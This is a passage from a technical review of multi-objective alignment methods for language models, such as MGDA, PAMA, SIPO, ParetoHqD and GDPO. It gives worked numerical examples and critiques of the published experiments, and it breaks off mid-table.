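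With humour as a third objective, MOPO scored higher than PARM on helpfulness (0.39 against 0.31) and humour (0.22 against 0.17) but lower on harmlessness (0.17 against 0.23), so neither dominates the other. Training on helpfulness alone gave 0.76 for helpfulness, −0.42 for humour and −0.23 for harmlessness.

Minimum levels seem most natural when the requirement is a plain number. In one experiment, Agnihotri and colleagues required response length to stay between a lower and an upper limit while the model improved on helpfulness. The mean length was within the range in every case.

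## Combining gradients so that no objective loses: PAMA and MGDA-Decoupled

With fixed weights on the objectives, training can make a model less harmless if it gains enough helpfulness. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) chooses new weights at every step so that all the objectives improve together. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) traces MGDA to work by Fliege and Svaiter in 2000 and Désidéri in 2012.

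### The shortest vector

An objective's gradient has one entry per model parameter and points in the direction that raises the objective fastest. MGDA computes a gradient gᵢ for each of n objectives, then solves

minimise ‖c₁g₁ + … + cₙgₙ‖, with every cᵢ ≥ 0 and c₁ + … + cₙ = 1.

The double bars stand for length, so the solution is the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients. MGDA moves the parameters in that direction.

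Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradients of its two objectives are (1, 0) and (−3, 1). The rate at which a step changes an objective is the dot product of the step and that objective's gradient. The plain sum of the gradients, (−2, 1), raises the second objective at a rate of 7 but lowers the first at a rate of 2. The shortest weighted average of the gradients has weights 13/17 and 4/17, which gives (1/17, 4/17). This step raises both objectives at a rate of 1/17.

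Geometry explains why the two rates are equal. If we draw the gradients as arrows from one point, their weighted averages all end on the straight line between the two tips. The shortest average meets that line at a right angle, so both gradients reach equally far in its direction. *AWM-VLA* (2026), which uses MGDA to train models that control robots, gives the general guarantee that every objective improves at a rate of at least the squared length of the shortest average. This assumes exact gradients and a small enough step.

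Progress can be slow when the gradients conflict. Even if we stretch the shortest vector to the length of the plain sum, it raises each objective at a rate of only 0.54.

MGDA also doesn't remove the problem of scale, because the choice of units still acts as a hidden weight. If we divide all the second objective's scores by ten, its gradient becomes (−0.3, 0.1), and the shortest vector points along (1, 13) instead of (1, 4). Both objectives still improve equally in the new units, but in the old units the second improves ten times as fast as the first.

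Two related methods, PCGrad and CAGrad, handle conflicts between gradients differently. PCGrad removes from each gradient the part that opposes another gradient, then adds what is left. In the example, this gives (0.1, 1.3), which raises the first objective at a rate of 0.1 and the second at a rate of 1. CAGrad searches near the average gradient for the direction that maximizes the smallest improvement across the objectives.

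### Where MGDA stops

MGDA stops when the shortest vector has length zero, meaning that some set of weights makes the gradients cancel out. A point where this happens is Pareto-stationary by definition. This condition is weak because if one objective's gradient is zero, MGDA can put all the weight on that objective and stop, however much the others could still improve.

*MGDA-Decoupled* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) shows that MGDA can stall at a point that is Pareto-stationary but not Pareto-optimal. Its example minimises two losses, each a function of two parameters. The first loss is the squared distance from the point (0, 1). The second is zero on the circle of radius 1 around the origin and rises steeply on either side. Both losses are zero at (0, 1), so that point dominates every other. But the second loss has a zero gradient everywhere on the circle, so every point on it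 is Pareto-stationary. MGDA stalled when it reached the circle, while minimising the equally weighted sum of the two losses reached (0, 1) in 1,201 steps.

MGDA takes no preference vector, so even when it reaches the Pareto front, the developer cannot choose where. The stopping point depends on the starting model, the scales of the scores and the data. A developer who finds the result too permissive has no obvious setting to change. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) incorporates preferences by starting from the user's weighted sum and applying a CAGrad correction. It caps each objective's share of the correction at the user's weight, so that an objective the user cares little about cannot dominate the step.

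### PAMA: one number instead of a gradient

To find the weights, MGDA compares n gradients with one another. Each gradient has as many entries as there are trainable parameters, d, so the computation grows as O(n²d). He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, propose PAMA, which reduces this to O(n).

Their starting point is that, for a single response, the gradients of all the objectives lie along one line. Each is the advantage Aᵢ on that objective times the same vector, which describes how to make the response more probable. PAMA drops the shared vector, leaving a convex problem with one number per objective:

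minimise (c₁A₁ + … + cₙAₙ)², with the same conditions on the weights.

A weighted average can take any value between the smallest advantage and the largest, so the solution is the value in that range closest to zero. If some advantages are positive and others negative, the solution is zero. If all are positive, it is the smallest advantage.

PAMA also replaces negative advantages with zero before solving, because He and Maghsudi think they make training unstable. They call this version of PPO "Noon", for "no negative". With both changes, PAMA makes a response more probable only if it scores better than expected on every objective, and it never directly makes a bad response less probable.

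In the firework example, PAMA would learn nothing from responses A to D if the model predicted a score of 0.5 on both helpfulness and harmlessness. A (0.9, 0.2) is 0.3 below the prediction on harmlessness, C (0.2, 0.9) is 0.3 below it on helpfulness, B (0.5, 0.5) only matches it, and D (0.4, 0.4) is below it on both.

Yet the model could still improve. If it gives each response a quarter of the time, shifting probability from D equally to A and C raises both average scores. MGDA would find that shift, because its gradients are averages over all four responses. He and Maghsudi leave this averaging out of their derivation and write that the omission makes no difference, but in this example it does.

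They also prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto-stationary point. The proof makes the common assumptions that the gradients change smoothly, the learning rate is small enough and the rewards are bounded. But this proof, too, uses a single probability instead of an average over responses, so a zero update from PAMA is not good evidence that the model has reached a Pareto-stationary point.

For ten objectives and ten billion parameters, He and Maghsudi estimate that choosing the weights takes about 10¹² operations with MGDA and ten with PAMA. Either method still needs a gradient over all the trainable parameters to update the model, so PAMA reduces the total computation by a much smaller factor. Memory is a more practical concern, since ten gradients for a 7-billion-parameter model would take up 140 GB at two bytes per entry. However, He and Maghsudi trained a 7-billion-parameter model with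 LoRA, which makes the gradients far shorter. Vári-Kakas and colleagues trained every parameter of a 2.6-billion-parameter model on four objectives and found that combining the gradients added negligible overhead.

He and Maghsudi compared PAMA with a fixed weighted sum and with MGDA-UB, an approximation of MGDA that needs less computation. The table gives average rewards on test prompts for two of their three experiments.

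| Model | Objective | MGDA-UB | Weighted sum | PAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (125 million parameters) | Positive sentiment | 1.47 | 1.62 | 2.32 |
| GPT-2 (125 million parameters) | Length | 1.19 | 1.23 | 1.42 |
| Llama 2 7B | Harmlessness | −0.28 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| Llama 2 7B | Length | 9.08 | 5.35 | 3.14 |

The GPT-2 models were trained to write long, positive film reviews, and PAMA did clearly better on both objectives. The training curves that He and Maghsudi plot cover eight runs. In an experiment that trained the larger GPT-2 XL for humour and length, the PAMA and weighted-sum models both learned to write longer responses, but only the PAMA model became much funnier.

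The Llama result is weaker than He and Maghsudi suggest when they write that PAMA effectively optimises both objectives. PAMA's responses were the shortest of the three models', at roughly 440 characters against 1,270 for MGDA-UB, and none of the three models dominates another. The GPT-2 XL and Llama experiments also each used one random seed.

The comparisons don't show why PAMA did well. MGDA-UB here computes its weights from the advantages, much as PAMA does, so full MGDA was not tested. The weighted sum also kept its negative advantages, and removing them, as PAMA does, might alone account for some of the gain.

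### PAMA on mathematics problems

In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested PAMA on a harder task, alongside their own methods for adjusting reward weights during training. They trained Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems accurately, concisely and clearly. PAMA's code was not public, so they reimplemented it from the PAMA paper, using the hyperparameters reported there.

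Under GRPO, PAMA solved about 36% of the problems, compared with about 83% for fixed weights. Its responses averaged 1,936 tokens, close to the limit of 2,048, while those from equal fixed weights averaged 687. Its clarity score was 0.39, compared with 0.94 for equal fixed weights. The results were similar under two other reinforcement learning algorithms, with PAMA solving 38% of the problems under REINFORCE and 34% under RLOO.

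PAMA's formula probably explains this. Each of the three rewards was either 0 or 1, and GRPO compared eight responses to each problem. If all eight pass the clarity test, none has a positive advantage on clarity, so PAMA learns nothing from that problem, even if only one of the eight has the right answer. Such ties must be common with rewards of 0 and 1. Lu and colleagues noticed that zero rewards in their own method led to longer and less accurate responses, probably because another term in the training objective, for the randomness of the output, then dominated. PAMA's responses were also longer and less accurate.

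A failed reimplementation alone can't show whether the method is flawed or the new code has a mistake. Lu and colleagues don't report the obvious check, which is to reproduce the film-review result first. They also changed the task, the number of objectives, the type of reward and the reinforcement learning algorithm, so their result doesn't contradict the original experiments. Panacea also did worse in a reimplementation than in its inventors' experiments. The result does show that a capable team following the published description could not get PAMA to work on mathematics. The explanation from the formula makes it less likely that a coding error was the only cause.

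*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) reports that PAMA again "fails to learn" on two smaller Qwen models. The two papers share a first author, so this is not an independent replication.

Lu and Jiang also tested MGDA, with mixed results. On Qwen3-1.7B, MGDA improved accuracy, conciseness and clarity together, whereas fixed weights improved some at the expense of others. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, MGDA improved conciseness and clarity but reduced accuracy, a trade-off it is meant to prevent. MGDA's guarantee assumes exact gradients, but training estimates them from sampled responses, so the guarantee may not hold. Lu and Jiang found that objectives could get worse even when their gradients did not strongly conflict, which suggests that resolving such conflicts is not enough to protect every objective.

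### MGDA-Decoupled: gradients from DPO

Vári-Kakas and colleagues avoid reinforcement learning altogether and give each objective its own DPO loss. They use UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts with four responses each, rated from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. For each objective, they keep every pair of responses whose ratings differ. At each training step they compute one loss Lᵢ and one gradient ∇Lᵢ per objective, then choose the weights that solve

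minimise ‖c₁∇L₁/L₁ + … + cₙ∇Lₙ/Lₙ‖.

Dividing by the loss helps estimate how much an objective still has to improve. A small gradient with a large loss suggests that the objective is far from its optimum, and the formula gives it more weight. In the circle example, MGDA-Decoupled reached the shared optimum in 265 steps, compared with 319 for a variant that scales every gradient to length 1.

"Decoupled" refers to the last step, which applies these weights to the original gradients instead of the rescaled ones. The method therefore loses MGDA's guarantee. If the improvement directions are again (1, 0) and (−3, 1), and the second objective's loss is twice the first's, the weights are 8/13 and 5/13. The resulting step is (−7/13, 5/13), which makes the first objective worse. The guarantee still holds when the losses are equal. All DPO losses start at log 2, so the problem may be small early in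 training.

The gains on UltraFeedback were small. GPT-4o compared each model's responses with the highest-rated response in the dataset, and the score was the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. For Gemma 2 2B, MGDA-Decoupled raised the overall score by 2.3 points over the starting model, compared with about 1 point for equal weights. For Qwen2.5 0.5B, the gains were 4.7 points with MGDA-Decoupled and about 4 with equal weights.

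MGDA-Decoupled beat equal weights on all four objectives with both models. Vári-Kakas and colleagues take this as a sign that it got closer to the Pareto front. But the margins were only 0.3 to 1.4 points, and the significance tests compared each method with the starting model, not with equal weights. On Qwen, the variant with gradients of length 1 did slightly better on three of the four objectives, so the two variants reached different trade-offs, neither of which anyone had chosen.

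UltraFeedback may be too easy a test because honesty and truthfulness overlap and all four objectives draw on the same responses. Vári-Kakas and colleagues also set the DPO penalty β to 0.5, which pulls every objective towards the same starting model. They expect larger gains where objectives conflict more, as helpfulness and harmlessness do, but they did not test harmlessness.

### Letting an objective lose for a while

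Pareto-Lenient Consensus, the method in *Beyond Compromise*, drops the requirement that no objective may get worse. The paper argues that methods like MGDA stop at poor compromises because reaching a better trade-off sometimes requires making one objective worse first.

The method starts from a weighted sum of advantages and reduces some of the penalties. When a response has a negative advantage on one objective, the algorithm computes a surplus S by adding up the weighted advantages on the other objectives and dividing by the norm of their weight vector. If S is at least zero, it multiplies the negative advantage by 2σ(−S/τ), where the temperature τ controls how sharply the penalty fades as S grows. With two objectives, S is the advantage on the other one.

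The next table shows three methods applied to the firework responses, with equal weights, an expected score of 0.5 on each objective and τ = 0.05. E and F are additional responses.

| Response | Scores | Advantages | Weighted sum | PAMA | Pareto-Lenient Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.4, −0.3) | 0.05 | 0 | 0.20 |
| B | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | (0.2, 0.9) | (−0.3, 0.4) | 0.05 | 0 | 0.20 |
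| D | (0.4, 0.4) | (−0.1, −0.1) | −0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| E | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| F | (0.7, 0) | (0.2, −0.5) | −0.15 | 0 | 0.09 |

PAMA reinforces only E, while Pareto-Lenient Consensus reinforces the two extremes, A and C, most strongly. Pareto-Lenient Consensus also encourages F, which is worrying because F is a little more helpful than expected but as harmful as the scale allows. The weighted sum discourages F, but Pareto-Lenient Consensus requires only that the other objectives gain something, even if the gain is smaller than the loss.

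*Beyond Compromise* proves that this leniency fades as training converges, assuming the advantages vary less and less from response to response. The paper also notes that the leniency might last much longer in noisy training. A developer with a strict safety requirement would probably want to exempt harmlessness from the rule.

Harmlessness did not decline in the experiments. With Llama 3.1 8B, a judge model gave Pareto-Lenient Consensus 5.71 for helpfulness and 9.28 for harmlessness, an average of 7.49. GAPO, a 2025 reinforcement learning method that applies MGDA to gradients scaled to length 1, got 5.18 and 8.87, an average of 7.03. But GAPO was not a strong baseline, since a model trained on just one of the two rewards averaged 7.13.

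The results also vary with the temperature τ, in no clear pattern. In a test on humour and helpfulness, the two rewards added up to 2.68 at τ = 0.01, 1.66 at 0.5, 2.38 at 1 and 1.77 at 5. A developer who adopts the method to avoid tuning weights would still have to tune τ.

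## Choosing training data by dominance: ParetoHqD and self-improvement towards Pareto optimality

MGDA and PAMA handle conflicts between objectives during training. Two methods from 2025 instead use Pareto dominance to change the training data so that fewer examples give the model conflicting signals. SIPO has the model write new responses that are better than both responses in an original pair. ParetoHqD selects a few hundred examples near the Pareto front of a large dataset and begins training on only those.

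### Pairs with contradictory labels

Datasets for multi-objective DPO often use the same pairs of responses for every objective, with a separate label for each objective. A pair is in conflict when its labels disagree. In the firework example, A (0.9, 0.2) is more helpful than C (0.2, 0.9) but less harmless, so the pair is in conflict.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, counted such pairs in two datasets. In BeaverTails, the helpfulness and harmlessness labels disagreed on 53.83% of pairs. Random labels would disagree on half, so knowing which response is more helpful barely helps predict which is more harmless. Conflicts were rarer in HelpSteer, where responses are rated for qualities such as correctness and verbosity, at 11.86% of pairs with three objectives and 17.94% with five. Random labels for five objectives would conflict on about 94%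 of pairs.

The simplest multi-objective version of DPO multiplies each objective's loss by its weight and adds the results. Let z be β log ρ(A) − β log ρ(C), where ρ(y) is again π(y|x)/π₀(y|x). A positive z means that training has shifted the model towards A. The loss for the pair is

L = −w₁ log σ(z) − w₂ log σ(−z),

where the first term comes from the helpfulness label and the second from the harmlessness label.

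Li and colleagues write that the two losses are exact opposites and that this disrupts learning on both objectives. The gradients do point in opposite directions, and with equal weights they cancel at the start of training, when z is 0. But the losses don't cancel, and L is lowest when σ(z) = w₁, so a developer who puts 70% of the weight on helpfulness gets a model that leans towards A, with z at about 0.85. Equal weights leave the model unchanged on this pair, as MODPO did.

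If both objectives prefer the same response, both terms become −log σ(z), and the weights have no effect because they sum to 1. The preference vector therefore affects this kind of training only through the conflicting pairs.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of conflicts by training on equal-sized subsets in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs conflicted. They used MODPO and DPO soups (rewarded soups made from DPO-trained experts). The front got worse on both datasets as the share of conflicting pairs rose. At 90%, the front from DPO soups fell almost to the performance of the model before alignment.

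However, fewer conflicts also narrowed the range of trade-offs the models covered, which Li and colleagues suggest happened because the data had become less versatile. A simpler explanation follows from the loss. Without any conflicts, the two experts in a soup train on identical labels, so they should end up almost the same, and mixing them in different proportions changes little.

The experiment also doesn't show that conflicting pairs do harm, because the subsets were the same size and each conflicting pair added replaced one on which the objectives agreed. The results could also mean that agreeing pairs push the front outwards while conflicting pairs spread it out. If so, a developer who wants a single balanced model might do well with few conflicting pairs, but one who wants to offer a choice of trade-offs would need them.

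### What is lost by dropping conflicts

A developer could discard the preference pairs on which the objectives conflict. In *Reward Consistency*, Xu, Tong and colleagues (2025) look for the kinds of data that ease conflicts between objectives. They keep a pair only if the preferred response scores higher on every objective, a criterion they call reward consistency.

The four firework responses form six pairs, and only B over D passes this test. A model trained on that pair would learn to avoid D, but it would not learn when to give the full instructions in A or the near-refusal in C.

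Requiring a gain on every objective is also stricter than dominance, which allows ties on some objectives. The difference matters little when reward models give scores with many decimal places, but a lot when scores are coarse. Among responses sampled during reinforcement learning for correctness and length, *GPDPO* (2026) found 52,421 usable comparisons under dominance and 6,374 under the stricter rule.

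Some direct evidence supports keeping conflicting pairs. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes a method that chooses which pairs to label within a fixed budget. In one test, the method did better than a variant that left out conflicting pairs and spent the same budget on others. The method chooses pairs on which the model does not yet match the labels. Because the model can never match both labels on a conflicting pair, such pairs tend to rank high without any special rule.

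Some conflicts, however, may be uninformative because they come from careless labels or from the way developers produce data. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* argues that alignment conflicts often arise because synthetic training data serves one objective at a time. Adding examples that serve several objectives at once would remove these conflicts, but dropping the conflicting pairs would not by itself supply those examples.

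*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* instead keeps all the pairs and handles the conflict in the gradients, using its capped version of CAGrad. It reports better trade-offs than earlier methods on summarisation and safety with Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models.

### SIPO: writing a response that beats both

Li and colleagues reject dropping conflicts because there are too many of them. Their method, SIPO (short for self-improvement towards Pareto optimality), tries to find a third response that is better than both originals on every objective. They call such a response Pareto-optimal, although it only has to dominate the two responses it replaces. The method has five steps:

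1. Train one expert per objective with DPO on the original pairs, including the conflicting ones.
2. For each conflicting pair, generate new responses to the prompt with multi-objective decoding, which combines the experts' probabilities token by token. Six preference vectors, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.2, give six different responses.
3. Have an expert review each response and suggest improvements, then have the mixture of experts that wrote the response revise it.
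4. Compare the new responses with the originals using six models, made by averaging the experts' parameters in the same six proportions. Keep a response only if all six models score it above both originals. If several pass, keep the one with the highest average score.
5. Train every expert again with DPO, using pairs in which the new response beats each original. An extra term in the loss directly raises the probability of the new response.

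Step 4 needs no separate reward model because a DPO-trained model's probabilities imply a reward. The pairs in step 5 have the same label for every objective, so they train all the experts towards the same preferences. The experts can still differ because of what they learned from the original labels in step 1.

One of the paper's examples shows how small a revision can be. A user asks what the United States should do to prevent people on welfare from having children. The original response proposes family support, tax credits for delaying childbirth, and sex education. The review warns against suggesting limits on reproductive choices. The revised response adds an opening sentence about people's right to make their own choices, which may well raise the harmlessness score, but it repeats nearly everything else, including the aim of preventing people on welfare from having children.

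Li and colleagues ran their main experiments with Llama 2 7B, on helpfulness and harmlessness in BeaverTails and on correctness and verbosity in HelpSteer. The process found an acceptable response for 2,102 of the 2,500 conflicting BeaverTails pairs they used (84%) and for 369 of 582 in HelpSteer (63%).

SIPO's plotted fronts were better than those of MODPO, DPO soups, weighted DPO losses and multi-objective decoding on both datasets. On BeaverTails, Li and colleagues report average gains of 2.1 points for helpfulness and 3.0 for harmlessness. The scores for these comparisons came from separate reward models that were not used to choose the responses. Alpaca 7B's context was too short for the reviews, so SIPO was run on it without the revision step, and it still beat the baselines.

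Several checks suggest that the selection and the focus on conflicts both matter:

- Replacing the filter in step 4 with a random choice of the same number of responses hurt more than removing the revisions. On HelpSteer, the result was sometimes worse than multi-objective decoding without any further training.
- Training again on the original conflicting labels, instead of the new pairs, gave the worst result of the alternatives tested.
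- Applying SIPO to pairs without conflicts brought no gain. This makes it less likely that the benefit came simply from extra training on the model's own responses.

None of these checks isolates the effect of dominance. Li and colleagues mention but did not test an alternative, which is to find one response more helpful than A and a different one more harmless than C, without requiring either to be good on both objectives. They expect this to work less well, but comparing it with SIPO would show whether a single response has to be better on every objective.

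### Does a better response exist?

To replace the pair A and C in the firework example, SIPO would need a response that scores above 0.9 on both helpfulness and harmlessness. If A scored badly on harmlessness because of a careless remark that the user didn't need, a better writer could probably write such a response. But if the exact figures make A harmful, no rewrite can remove the harm without making the response less helpful, and the developer still has to choose which objective to favor.

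SIPO finds a replacement for 84% of pairs on BeaverTails, but this figure is hard to accept as a measure of how many conflicts are avoidable. Li and colleagues describe the BeaverTails objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness, as conflicting more strongly than those in HelpSteer, yet SIPO found replacements more often on BeaverTails.

Scores from the separate reward models also conflicted with the filter's selections. On HelpSteer, the new responses scored higher on average than the better original for both objectives, with verbosity rising from 1.8 to 2.3. On BeaverTails, they were much more harmless but averaged 0.4 points lower on helpfulness than the more helpful original. By these scores, at least some of the new responses must have failed the test SIPO used to select them.

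Training on these responses still improved the BeaverTails front, mostly in helpfulness, possibly because a training example only has to be better than what the model currently produces, which it can be without dominating the two originals. If so, the strict requirement in step 4 may mainly select generally good responses.

SIPO leaves conflicts out of the second round of training when it finds no replacement for them, and these probably include many of the real conflicts between objectives. The model's behavior in those cases therefore depends on the original experts and on how the developer weights them.

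### ParetoHqD: a hundred examples for each preference

*ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses individual responses instead of pairs and trains a model to reproduce them, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The method is based on an earlier finding that 1,000 carefully chosen examples can be enough to align a model, but it uses dominance to choose the examples automatically.

The first stage scores every response in the dataset with a reward model for each objective. Non-dominated sorting then arranges the responses in ranked layers. The method keeps rank 1, adds rank 2 if there are too few examples, and continues until it has enough. Eleven preference vectors with 100 examples each would require 1,100 examples, but Gu and colleagues set the minimum at half that, 550, because similar preferences can share examples. This is a tiny fraction of a dataset with 160,000 prompts.

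Next, the method matches examples to preferences. For a preference vector w, it draws a line in the space of scores from the ideal point r_max through the point

W = r_min + w ⊙ (r_max − r_min).

Here r_max and r_min contain the highest and lowest scores on each objective in the whole dataset, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The 100 kept examples closest to this line become the training set for w. A separate copy of the model trains on each set for 200 steps of eight examples, or 16 passes over the 100 responses.

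In the firework example, scores on both objectives range from 0.2 to 0.9. With equal weights, W is (0.55, 0.55), so the line is the diagonal on which both scores are equal. B lies on this line, and A and C are far from it. With all the weight on helpfulness, W is (0.9, 0.2) and the line passes through A.

An equal-weight sum would pick A and C instead, and a model trained on both would sometimes give full instructions and otherwise nearly refuse. ParetoHqD trains the balanced model on B, so it should behave more consistently. The usual objection to weighted sums is stronger here than for policies, because the method selects single examples and cannot select a random mixture of A and C.

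Because sixteen passes over 100 examples risk overfitting, the method adds a second stage. Three of the first-stage models, those closest to full weight on each objective and to equal weights, each respond to 10,000 random prompts. The method scores and sorts each model's responses as before. Each of the eleven models then trains on 50 more examples near its line, taken from whichever of the three sets best matches its preference vector. Generating these responses takes about 83.5% of the total compute, but the number of sets does not grow with the number of preferences. Each additional preference vector adds only about 0.56 GPU hours per round of fine-tuning.

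Gu and colleagues tested ParetoHqD with Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF and on summaries of Reddit posts. The table gives the results for harmlessness and helpfulness on HH-RLHF. The collapse rate is the percentage of responses that repeat a short phrase more than three times or have fewer than five words.

| Method | Preference vectors | Collapse rate | GPU hours | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted-sum reinforcement learning, one run per vector | 5 | 35.39% | 2,272.84 | 0.378 |
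| Rewarded soups | 11 | 31.29% | 923.68 | 0.361 |
| Multi-objective decoding | 11 | 49.71% | 923.68 | 0.355 |
| MODPO | 5 | 13.99% | 514.19 | 0.507 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 11 | 41.88% | 132.47 | 0.633 |
| ParetoHqD | 11 | 7.03% | 55.87 | 0.753 |

ParetoHqD also had the best plotted front for the summaries and for a version of the HH-RLHF task with humour as a third objective.

The margins are large, but the baselines look weak. Reinforcement learning directly maximises the scores that go into the hypervolume, so it is strange that it reached only half the hypervolume of a model that imitated about 150 responses. In one test conversation, a user reveals a plan to extort millions from a chief executive. The reinforcement learning model's reply repeated "What?" a dozen times, while ParetoHqD's reply called it a terrible plan. A model that breaks down like this was probably not well trained.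 The two methods with only five preference vectors also had fewer points to cover the front.

### How much does dominance contribute?

In Gu and colleagues' comparison, nearly all of the reduction in collapsed responses came from training on a few high-scoring examples, and a weighted sum selected those about as well as dominance did. Llama 2 7B had a collapse rate of 18.63% before fine-tuning. Training on the whole dataset, with no selection by weights, raised this to 35.74%. Training on the 100 examples with the highest weighted sums gave 6.74%, and the first stage of ParetoHqD gave 6.11%. These results point to a different cause of collapse from the one Gu and colleagues propose, which is that weighted sums make a model learn conflicting patterns.

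Dominance and preference lines made more difference to the range of trade-offs. When Gu and colleagues selected examples by weighted sum, the training sets for different preferences overlapped heavily, so the models behaved alike. They also built a subset of HH-RLHF whose Pareto front has a non-convex region. The weighted sum selected no examples from that region, as the theory predicts, and models trained on the selected examples left part of the front uncovered.

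ParetoHqD both removes dominated examples and measures distance to a line, so these comparisons don't separate the two effects. A weighted sum with positive weights always ranks a response above any it dominates, so weighted-sum selection already favours examples near the front. The wider range is therefore probably due more to the lines than to the sorting. Choosing examples near each line by weighted sum, without sorting, would help test this.

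### Errors in the scores

Selecting the highest-scoring examples also selects those that the reward model overrates. If true scores and errors both follow bell curves, and the errors are half as spread out as the true scores, error accounts on average for a fifth of a selected example's lead over the rest. This rises to half when the errors are as spread out as the true scores. Selecting by dominance does little to prevent this, because one inflated score is enough to keep an example from being dominated.

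ParetoHqD is particularly vulnerable to this because it keeps only a very small share of the examples, and because Gu and colleagues used the same reward models to select the data and to evaluate the results. If the harmlessness model overrates a certain style of refusal, ParetoHqD will select refusals in that style, the trained model will imitate them, and the evaluation will count this as an improvement.

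The method also compares responses to different prompts, so a recipe can dominate an answer about fireworks. Reward models have no common zero across prompts, so a score of 0.8 on one prompt is not necessarily better than 0.6 on another. Even with perfect scores, a helpful and harmless response is easier to write when the question is benign. The examples on the Pareto front may therefore come mostly from easy prompts, and the model may learn little from them about requests where the two objectives conflict. Sorting the responses to each prompt separately would avoid this, but it would require several responses per prompt.

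SIPO compares responses to the same prompt, which avoids the problem with scales. Its weakness is that the same expert models write, revise and score the new responses, so a flaw that an expert fails to detect can affect both the responses and the scores used to filter them. Li and colleagues could see the drop in helpfulness on BeaverTails only because they scored the selected responses with separate reward models. The same check would take little effort on ParetoHqD's few hundred examples, and people could even read them all.

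## Learning from conflicting rewards by pairwise dominance: GPDPO

ParetoHqD and SIPO use dominance to prepare data before training. Group Pareto-dominance policy optimisation (GPDPO), published in October 2026, applies it during reinforcement learning to responses the model has just generated. GPDPO builds on GRPO and two successors from earlier in 2026, GDPO and GD²PO. It differs from these three methods, and they from each other, mainly in how they treat a response that is better than its group's average on one reward and worse on another.

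### GDPO: normalising each reward first

GRPO adds up multiple rewards before normalising the total, so the reward that varies most has the most influence. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove that for uncorrelated rewards and large groups, the correlation between a reward and the advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. If two rewards have standard deviations of 5 and 1, the correlations are 0.98 and 0.20, so the second reward has little effect on training.

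One experiment trained a small Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under GRPO, the model avoided difficult Japanese words until it stopped using Japanese altogether. One of its outputs was a simple English paraphrase, which scored 0.99 for readability.

MO-GRPO normalises each reward separately and then adds the results. GDPO, published four months later, uses the same idea with weights:

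Aᵢ(y) = (rᵢ(y) − mean(rᵢ)) / std(rᵢ),

A(y) = w₁A₁(y) + … + wₘAₘ(y).

GDPO calculates the mean and standard deviation of each reward from the responses to one prompt. It then normalises A(y) again across the whole batch of prompts, so that updates don't grow as developers add rewards.

Normalising each reward separately also keeps distinctions that GRPO loses. Suppose a group has two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards, and the first response fails both tests. GRPO gives the responses the same advantages whether the second passes one test or both. GDPO's advantages, before the batch step, are twice as large when the second passes both.

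*GDPO* reports gains over GRPO in tool calling, where a model has to choose an external function and fill in its arguments. Averaged over five runs with Qwen2.5 1.5B, accuracy rose from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. Models trained with a version of GRPO that only left out the division by the standard deviation never learned the format.

Even with normalised rewards, weights are an unreliable way to set priorities. In a test on mathematics problems with a limit of 4,000 tokens, halving the weight on length barely changed how often responses ran over the limit, because the length reward was much easier to earn than the one for correctness. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 53.1% to 57.7%, but also raised the share of overlong responses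 from 0.2% to 12.3%.

Other teams have found smaller benefits from GDPO, or none. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) used seven rewards to train models of four sizes to write code. GDPO's average score was within 0.2 points of GRPO's at three of the sizes and 1.6 points higher at the largest. One drawback of separate normalisation, which may matter here, is that it gives a reward full influence even when the responses hardly differ on it, and some of those small differences will be noise.

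### GD²PO: discarding responses with mixed advantages

GDPO still adds the advantages together at the end. A response with an advantage of 1 on helpfulness and −1 on harmlessness gets a total of 0, the same as a response that is average on both. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD²PO*, argue that such cancellation wastes training, and remove these responses from the update. Their hard filter is

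g(y) = 1 if no two of the advantages A₁(y), …, Aₘ(y) have opposite signs, and 0 otherwise.

An advantage of exactly zero counts as neutral. The training algorithm multiplies the total advantage by g(y), so a discarded response has no effect. It also multiplies each prompt's updates by the share of responses the filter kept, because a prompt with few remaining responses gives less reliable evidence.

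A softer version keeps a response if |w₁A₁ + … + wₘAₘ| is more than a fraction τ of |w₁A₁| + … + |wₘAₘ|. This is still demanding, because with two equally weighted rewards and τ = 0.8, a response whose advantages have opposite signs is kept only if one advantage is more than nine times the other in magnitude.

The next table applies the methods to four new responses with invented scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. The group's mean scores are 0.5 and 0.6, respectively. The weights are equal, and the GDPO column leaves out the batch step.

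| Response | Scores | Difference from the means | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage | Hard filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0.9, 0.4) | (+0.4, −0.2) | 1.63 | 0.35 | discarded |
| Q | (0.8, 0.3) | (+0.3, −0.3) | 0 | −0.33 | discarded |
| R | (0.1, 0.9) | (−0.4, +0.3) | −0.82 | 0.05 | discarded |
| S | (0.2, 0.8) | (−0.3, +0.2) | −0.82 | −0.06 | discarded |

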